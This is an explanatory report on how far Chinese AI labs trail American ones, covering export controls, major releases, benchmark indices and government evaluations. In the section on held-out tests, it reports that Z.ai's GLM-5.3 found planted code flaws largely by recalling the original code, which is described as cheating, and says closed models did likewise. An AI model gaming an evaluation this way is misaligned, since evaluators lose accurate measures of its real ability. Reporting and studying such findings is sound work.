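# How far Chinese AI labs are behind American ones, and how they work and compete

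## The labs, the export rules and the meanings of "behind"

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies have led since the current wave of AI began with OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022. Observers disagree about how far behind the Chinese companies are, and in 2026 alone their estimates ranged from a few weeks to a year. They also disagree about why the gap is not larger, given that Chinese developers have fewer and weaker chips. Some credit the working culture of the Chinese labs and the fierce competition among them. Others point to the copying of American models, and others to the chips that reach China despite American export rules.

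### The Chinese developers

The Chinese labs best known abroad are start-ups. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Z.ai's models are called GLM. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It had raised roughly $500 million by the end of 2025, according to *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by Hugging Face, whose website hosts most freely downloadable models. Around that time, Z.ai and another start-up, MiniMax, announced plans to go public.

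Inside China these start-ups are small next to the large technology companies, which have their own cloud services, apps and customers. Alibaba publishes Qwen, a family of models in many sizes. By Hugging Face's count, other developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek's models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a research team named Seed and a chatbot, Doubao, that passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. The company publishes some of its work and competes mainly through its products. Tencent first put DeepSeek's models into its consumer apps and only later released its own, the Hunyuan or HY series. Baidu's chief executive had argued against openness, but the company later released its Ernie 4.5 models for download.

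Firms from other trades now train models too. Xiaomi sells phones and cars, Meituan delivers food, and Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay. According to Hugging Face, once strong models could be downloaded at low cost, a company with its own customers and data could afford to build one fitted to its business. Gul reports that within a year of its launch, Xiaomi's MiMo series accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though heavy use can reflect a low price as much as high capability. He also reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Hugging Face already listed Meituan among the model makers in February 2026, so Gul is wrong to date the company's entry into the field to LongCat 2.0's release that June.

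A dozen or more Chinese labs compete to have the country's best model, and in the spring and summer of 2026 the lead passed from one company to another within weeks. An estimate for DeepSeek alone therefore doesn't show how far China as a whole trails.

### The American comparison group

The American field is narrower. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI all train models, but Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and most comparisons with China use those three.

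All three brought out new models in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that combines many tests into one index, placed Neon third with 61 points, behind the OpenAI and Anthropic models (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). On the firm's separate index for coding agents, which are programs that write and run code over many steps, Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58. The American model to compare with Chinese ones therefore depends on the test, and even a comparison made in October uses outdated American models.

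### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights after each error. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use. Developers make it useful in post-training. They show it examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning.

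A lab can repeat the second stage, post-training, without redoing the first. Moonshot did something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as building on the earlier Kimi K3, with more reinforcement learning for coding, 3D design, financial research and long-running tasks. Post-training is one reason a lab can release an improved model a few months after the last.

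Both stages use compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. So do the many experiments before a training run and the work of answering users afterwards. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the US House committee on competition with China that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion in 2025 and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These sums cover far more than model training, and most are plans, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that the American companies have more compute.

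Chinese labs have responded by getting more out of each chip. A widespread technique called mixture of experts divides a model into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates about 104 billion at a time, under 4 percent. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory but can reduce quality. American labs use such methods too, but Chan says efficiency is more central to the Chinese labs' research, largely out of necessity.

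Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines. They are often called "open source", but that overstates their openness, because the developers usually keep the training data and much of the training code private. The best American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a partner's. There are exceptions in both countries. ByteDance keeps much of its work closed, while Google and OpenAI publish smaller open models, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out.

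Distillation is the training of one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. A lab may distill its own large model to get a smaller, cheaper one. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

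### US export controls, 2022 to mid-2026

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. The first rules required a licence, which exporters could rarely expect to get, for chips above set limits on processing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the dominant maker, responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and fell just under the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover those chips too, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. In December 2024 the US government added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need. The second Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, dropped its opposition to those sales that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to let approved Chinese customers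 buy the much stronger H200. Brookings reports that the Chinese government then limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. The most advanced American chips were still restricted in the spring of 2026. Chan judged that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up China's own chipmaking in the longer run. He thought the labs had kept close through some mixture of efficiency, smuggled chips, distillation and computing power rented abroad. The US government moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026.

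### The main Chinese releases

Five releases come up again and again in arguments about the gap:

- **January 2025, DeepSeek R1.** An open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek's sudden fame wiped $1 trillion off the value of US technology stocks, in Gul's account.
- **November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking.** Moonshot's open-weight reasoning model, which the company designed to run with weights of only four bits each.
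- **April 2026, DeepSeek V4.** The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports.
- **June 2026, GLM-5.2.** Z.ai's model reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding.
- **July 2026, Kimi K3.** With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by Moonshot's account the largest open-weight model to date.

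Smaller updates have followed. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, with better reasoning, coding and visual understanding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released K3.1 Pro within weeks of it.

### Three meanings of "behind"

"Behind" may refer to a score gap, the difference between the best American and the best Chinese result on a test. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put this gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, a figure of about 3 percent had appeared in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper China Daily. Such numbers are easy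 to follow from month to month, but they depend heavily on the choice of test. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios declared the American lead gone, partly because K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a web page. Moonshot's own launch post said that K3 still trailed both models in overall performance.

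Others mean a time lag, the months between an American model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Chan spoke in April 2026 of "several months or more", and Axios reports that before K3, American policymakers had taken comfort in a lag of six to twelve months. Mozilla estimated the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These figures measure different things. Mozilla's covers China's open-weight models as a group, while CAISI's eight months covers a single model from DeepSeek, and each uses its own method of converting scores into months.

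Measuring the gap also requires deciding which date counts as a model's release. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Google's Gemini 4 Argon first appeared on 30 September but became generally available only on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A difference of two weeks either way hardly matters to an estimate of eight months, but it matters a great deal to a claim that the gap has shrunk to weeks.

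A score gap and a time lag can change differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best American model scores 100 points on an open-ended scale at the start of the first year. American models improve by 2 points a month during that year and by 4 points a month after it. Chinese labs reach every American level exactly six months later.

| Months since the start | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Score gap | Time lag |
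|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 124 | 112 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 15 | 136 | 118 | 18 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 148 | 124 | 24 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 172 | 148 | 24 points | 6 months |

The score gap doubles although the Chinese labs are no further behind in time, because the gap in points equals the time lag multiplied by the average American pace over the months of the lag. A steady score gap while the American pace is accelerating is therefore a sign that the Chinese labs are catching up. If the gap in the example had stayed at 12 points in the second year, the lag would have shrunk to three months. A test with a maximum score can make the follower appear to be catching up in time when it is not, because the leader has little room left to improve and the follower closes the score gap without getting any faster. The fall from 9 to 6 percent in the gap reported by Bloomberg Intelligence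 is therefore good evidence that Chinese scores had come closer, but it does not show that the lag had shrunk by a third.

Both measures normally use models that the public can try. A third meaning of "behind" is the distance to models that American labs have but haven't released. Anthropic is the clearest case. In early April 2026 it began giving a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. At the time, the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. The first version for general use, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June with restrictions on hacking and on sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two current versions are the same underlying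 model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic approves. A comparison with Fable in cybersecurity or biology may therefore understate what Anthropic has.

The lag can vary considerably with the starting date. If a Chinese model had fully matched the April preview on 16 July, the day K3 came out, the lag would be about five weeks counted from Fable 5's public release, but more than three months counted from the preview. The preview must also have existed inside Anthropic for some time before April. Outsiders can date a restricted release that a company announces, but not a model still in internal use. Chinese labs also finish models before they publish them, so comparing what each side holds would need information from both.

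## What public benchmark scores show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or mathematics problems, with a rule for marking them. Outsiders can run most benchmarks on any model they can access, so benchmark scores are most of the published evidence on the gap. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and testers move on to a harder one. Models from 2023 and 2026 may therefore have no test in common, so researchers have to combine many tests into one scale to follow the gap across those years.

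### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI maintains such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted its method from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In that theory, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty, scaled by how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. They predict the share of a benchmark that a model gets right as

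score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which expresses how sharply the benchmark discriminates. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50 percent. As C rises above D, the score climbs towards 100 percent along an S-shaped curve, and as C falls below D, it sinks towards zero.

OpenAI's o3 has a fitted capability of 2.51, and its successor, GPT-5, has 2.65. An old language test called WinoGrande anchors the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula predicts scores of 92.5 percent for o3 and 93.4 percent for GPT-5 on that test, a difference of less than one point. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.51 and a slope of 4, it would predict 50 percent for o3 and 64 percent for GPT-5.

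The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are unknown in advance, so fitting software starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit can place two models on one scale even if nobody has run the same test on both, because chains of other models with overlapping tests connect them.

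Epoch then rescales the numbers to make them easier to read. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 of the original units a year, which converts to about 13 ECI points, so one point is roughly a month of progress at the frontier.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The same problem arises when comparing countries. If Chinese labs are three months behind in coding and nine months behind in mathematics, the ECI will show a lag somewhere in between, which is too long for coding and too short for mathematics.

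### From 14 months to seven

Epoch AI used the index to compare the two countries, with data up to December 2025. Every model that had led the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, whose score no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

Epoch works out the lag for each day separately. It takes the best Chinese score so far, finds the last time the leading American model was no better, and counts the months since then. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Four models from 2025 show how this works in practice:

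| Model | Release | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 | 141.78 to 146.09 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 | 144.48 to 148.80 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 145.26 | 141.93 to 148.42 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 145.05 | 142.80 to 146.99 |

The Qwen model came out 3.3 months after o3, and Kimi K2 Thinking came out 6.7 months after o3. The lag seems to have doubled between July and November because Kimi K2 Thinking did not improve on the Qwen model's score, not because Chinese models got worse. A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops immediately.

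Neither Chinese model caught up with o3. They fell 1.5 and 1.7 points short, which is more than Epoch's tolerance of one point. The lag is 3.3 months if counted from the release of o3, when American labs passed the level that China reached in July. It is exactly four months if counted from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last American leader that the Qwen model did match. Epoch probably counted in the second way, since its stated minimum is four months.

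The confidence intervals of all four models overlap. If one point corresponds to a month of progress, an interval four to six points wide spans four to six months, about as long as the lag itself. Based on these data, the Qwen model may have matched o3 after three months, or it may have been no better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The seven-month average is more reliable than the estimates of 3.3 and 6.7 months because an average over three years varies much less than a comparison of any two models.

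Even if the lag in months has halved since 2024, the score gap may not have, because top scores now rise faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024. At the new pace, the top score rises about as much in seven months as it used to in 14. By December 2025, the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, led the best Chinese one by 8.7 points.

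### The first half of 2026

A later Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average score gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open-weight models in that period were Chinese, so these figures also serve as estimates for China.

The four-month estimate depends on a lenient rule. Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher raised the average lag to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average open-weight lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so these estimates don't show that the lag was shrinking. The earlier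 figure also covers years when Meta's Llama was among the best open-weight models, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the lag for Chinese models alone.

Epoch says its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. The leading closed labs also do not always release their best models.

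Chinese labs took longer than these averages to overtake particular American models. By Epoch's scores from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 fell 0.06 points short of it on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, after 8.4 months. These figures are peaks, because the lag falls sharply on the day a Chinese model overtakes an American one. On 20 April it dropped from 8.4 months to about five, because Kimi K2.6 also passed GPT-5.1 and American labs had first exceeded K2.6's level only in November 2025. Measurements taken just after such a release therefore show a shorter lag than those taken just before it.

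### What a percentage lead means

By contrast, the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, states that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". It puts the American lead at 2.7 percent, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same request and pick the better one.

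Arena's points are Elo ratings, a system from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

Here P is the probability that the model with rating R₁ beats the model with rating R₂. The curve has the same shape as the one used for the ECI, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. For a difference of 39 points, P is 0.56, so users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, compared with 50 if the two models were rated equally.

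That is a real but modest advantage, and "2.7 percent" is not a meaningful measure of it, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predicted win rates would stay the same, but the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent.

Arena also measures capability only partly, because when two models both answer an everyday request well, users choose between them by style or layout. Two models may get nearly equal votes even though one solves research problems that the other cannot, so Stanford's finding of near-parity and Epoch's estimate of a lag of several months can both be correct.

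Bloomberg Intelligence's series has a similar problem. Its fall from 9 to 6 percent between May and June 2026 more likely reflects a single strong release than a steady trend. The size of the gap is just as uncertain. On the Artificial Analysis index in mid-June, the best American model scored 60 and the best Chinese one 51, a gap of 15 percent, which is more than twice Bloomberg's figure for the same models that month.

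The 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October may not be comparable with Bloomberg's figures, because it is unclear whether both are based on the same tests. If the 3 percent refers to Arena ratings, it equals about 45 points. That is slightly more than Stanford's 39, so the gap would not have narrowed since the spring.

### Kimi K3's scores

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models to its smallest of the year on several public rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that K3 entered the firm's Intelligence Index in third place with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56). The best Chinese score before K3 was GLM-5.2's 51, so the gap fell from nine points to three in a day.

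K3 did well on individual tests of professional work and web design. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it first, with 53 percent, on a test of automated work across business software. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on tasks from finance, health care, law and other occupations, K3 had an Elo rating of 1,668, compared with 1,760 for Fable 5 and 1,190 for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6. By the usual formula, Fable 5 would beat K3 63 percent of the time, and K3 would beat K2.6 about 94 percent of the time. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office projects, so tuning to published questions cannot explain all of its success. On web design, DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports a preliminary Elo rating of 1,679 and first place in six of seven categories.

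K3's results were much weaker elsewhere. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics in the full list and nothing on long documents, hacking or biology. These results can show that K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but they are too narrow to support a claim about its general capability.

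### From weeks to eight months

Commentators estimated very different lags from these results. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. The Artificial Analysis ranking implies a gap of that size. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, putting it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

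scaling01 made this calculation and then argued against relying on it. Short coding problems and agent tasks made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and the firm chose the weights by hand. The index also takes no account of how hard each test is or how well it separates strong models, which the ECI estimates from the data. scaling01 therefore considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness and a poor one of general capability.

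Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 computed one from Epoch's first test results and some of Moonshot's own. It came to 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. This placed K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's leading models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

K3 was therefore either six weeks or five months behind on the same day, depending on the index. The five-month figure is the better guide to overall capability, because the ECI draws on a wider range of tests and weights them by how informative they are. It is still imprecise, since K3's interval allows for a lag of three to seven months. On Epoch's scores from May, the low end of the interval, 153.9, is about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the high end, 158.2, is the level of GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

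In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relied less on scores and reached a similar estimate. He put the lag at four months or more, with six as his median guess. One of his reasons was that K3 was clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so the lag could not be under three months. He also expected the benchmarks to overstate K3's ability, because Moonshot had run them all at the highest effort setting, at which a model writes far more text before it answers, and because he thought part of K3's skill came from training on Claude's answers. He attributed much of the improvement over earlier Kimi models to an increase in size that Moonshot could not soon repeat. K3's unofficial ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which supports his view that the model was about as good as one should have expected.

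Mowshowitz thought K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. On pre-training, he cited the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged K3 by its performance on math problems that a model must answer immediately, without working through steps. Greenblatt placed K3's pre-training about halfway between that of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 and, after allowing for some other advantages, estimated a lag of around eight months. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 was also eight months, though it used different tests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had since joined OpenAI, found K3 about equal in agentic coding to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of roughly three and a half to six and a half months. Ball works for a competitor, but he also called K3 "a very good model" and said that distillation could not explain away its performance.

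All these judgements date from K3's first days. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned within hours of the launch that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate the model's abilities. Still, everyone who looked beyond a single ranking estimated a lag of at least three months, and most estimates fell between four and six months.

Forecasts of how long Chinese labs will need to reach the current American level usually give a longer time. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and projected that the leading Chinese models would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai pointed to late December 2026, or a little under nine months.

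### After the American releases of autumn 2026

K3 soon lost its high position. By early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot fifth among labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A few days later, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that the two American models shared first place.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it in fourth place on version 4.3.2 of the index, with 55 points. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it had passed even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap to the leader was three points, the same as in July. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which widened the gap to 12 points.

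| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 4 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | 4 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| 23 to 26 October | 4.3.2 | Leading model: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Mid-November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 19 |

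Artificial Analysis changed its index between 26 and 27 October, while the models stayed the same. It replaced or revised tests that carry 65 percent of the new index's weight, and for the first time most of the index, 60 percent, relied on private questions or answers. The top American score stayed at 58, although harder questions alone should have lowered every score. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost nine points and ended up 11 below GPT-6 Astra, which it had beaten a few days earlier.

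This fits Epoch's warning that open-weight models do worse on private tests, but it isn't conclusive, because the index's subjects changed at the same time. Scientific work now makes up a quarter of the index, and a new coding test measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be weaker at those tasks whether or not the tests are private. In either case, the three-point gaps of July and October depended a good deal on the choice of tests, so they are poor evidence that Chinese labs had nearly caught up.

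The American releases of November widened the gap further. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's model in first place with 65 points, 19 more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, five points above its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60. The index version stayed the same, so the gap grew from 12 points to 19 because of changes in the models, not the tests. This runs against a July projection by scaling01, which extended the trends on the index and found Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027. scaling01 distrusted that projection for the reasons already given.

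Converting 19 points into months is harder. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that on the Progress Index, a continuous scale that Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model released 93 days earlier. The article doesn't name the American model, and the gap it gives, 11 to 12 points, is from December and leaves out Fable 5.2.

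Intelligence Index scores can be used to roughly estimate the gap in months. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two leading models in early September, has 57 points on version 5, and Fable 5.2 reached 65 on 9 November, so the American frontier rose by about eight points in two months. At four points a month, the 12-point gap in late October corresponds to three months, which matches EconoTimes, and the 19-point gap in November corresponds to nearly five. The November gap is largely due to one unusually large improvement by Anthropic, and a single strong Chinese release could narrow it as quickly as K3 narrowed the gap in July.

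## What government and held-out tests show

The gap between American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index grew from 3 points to 12 when the firm moved most of the index to private questions or answers. Governments and security firms also run private tests, which often place Chinese models further behind than the developers' own figures do. A held-out test, whose makers keep the questions private, can give a different result from a public one for several reasons, not all of which mean the public score was wrong.

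### Why private and public tests disagree

A public test's questions, or something close to them, may be in a model's training data. This can happen without anyone intending it, because benchmarks circulate online and developers train on text from the internet. The security firm Irregular found a related effect in GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the firm planted flaws in open-source code and had the model look for them. Code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw partly by detecting what has changed, even without internet access. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this kind of familiarity can raise scores in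 both countries, and it distorts a comparison only if one side benefits more.

Developers can also train a model on many problems like those in a well-known test. The model then gets better at that type of problem and answer format without having seen the actual questions. The format alone can affect scores. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 5 to 10 percent lower without the answer format that Z.ai recommends.

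Models sometimes score lower on a private test than on a public one because the two tests measure different skills. A private test of long programming jobs will rank models differently from a public test of exam questions, even if no model has seen either. A lower private score is therefore weak evidence that a lab tuned its model to the public test, unless both tests measure the same skill and other models' scores fall less.

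### CAISI and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI has published most of the government evidence on Chinese models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and its superiors have a stake in the results. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The centre has since changed its name, and its current mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These interests don't make its scores wrong, but they are a good reason to give more weight to the scores that others can check.

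CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results in December. It judged Moonshot's model the most capable Chinese model when it was released. The American lead varied widely from test to test. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On problems from a Stanford mathematics competition for schools, K2 Thinking was slightly ahead, with 93.1 percent to GPT-5's 91.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, K2 Thinking solved 40 percent and GPT-5 solved 73.5.

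K2 Thinking also trailed Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older, on both of CAISI's hacking tests and on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in published software. K2 Thinking fixed 56.2 percent of the bugs, and Opus 4 fixed 66.7 percent. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, one of the hacking tests, are public, so private questions can't explain the gaps on those two. K2 Thinking did well on tests that ask for one correct answer but worse when it had to work as an agent, running commands, reading the results and correcting its own mistakes.

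### DeepSeek V4

CAISI released a broader evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. It used nine tests in five domains, including two held-out tests. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden checks determine how much of the new version works. The other, ARC-AGI-2, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation and consists of puzzles in which the solver infers an abstract rule from a few examples. CAISI used the test's "semi-private" set, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

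| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
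| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Estimated rating | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the ratings with a method closely related to the ECI's and gives each of the five domains equal weight. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, released the same month as V4, leads it by 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, which is why CAISI estimates an eight-month lag.

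CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which describes a steady lag rather than a growing one. The gap in rating points may still have widened.

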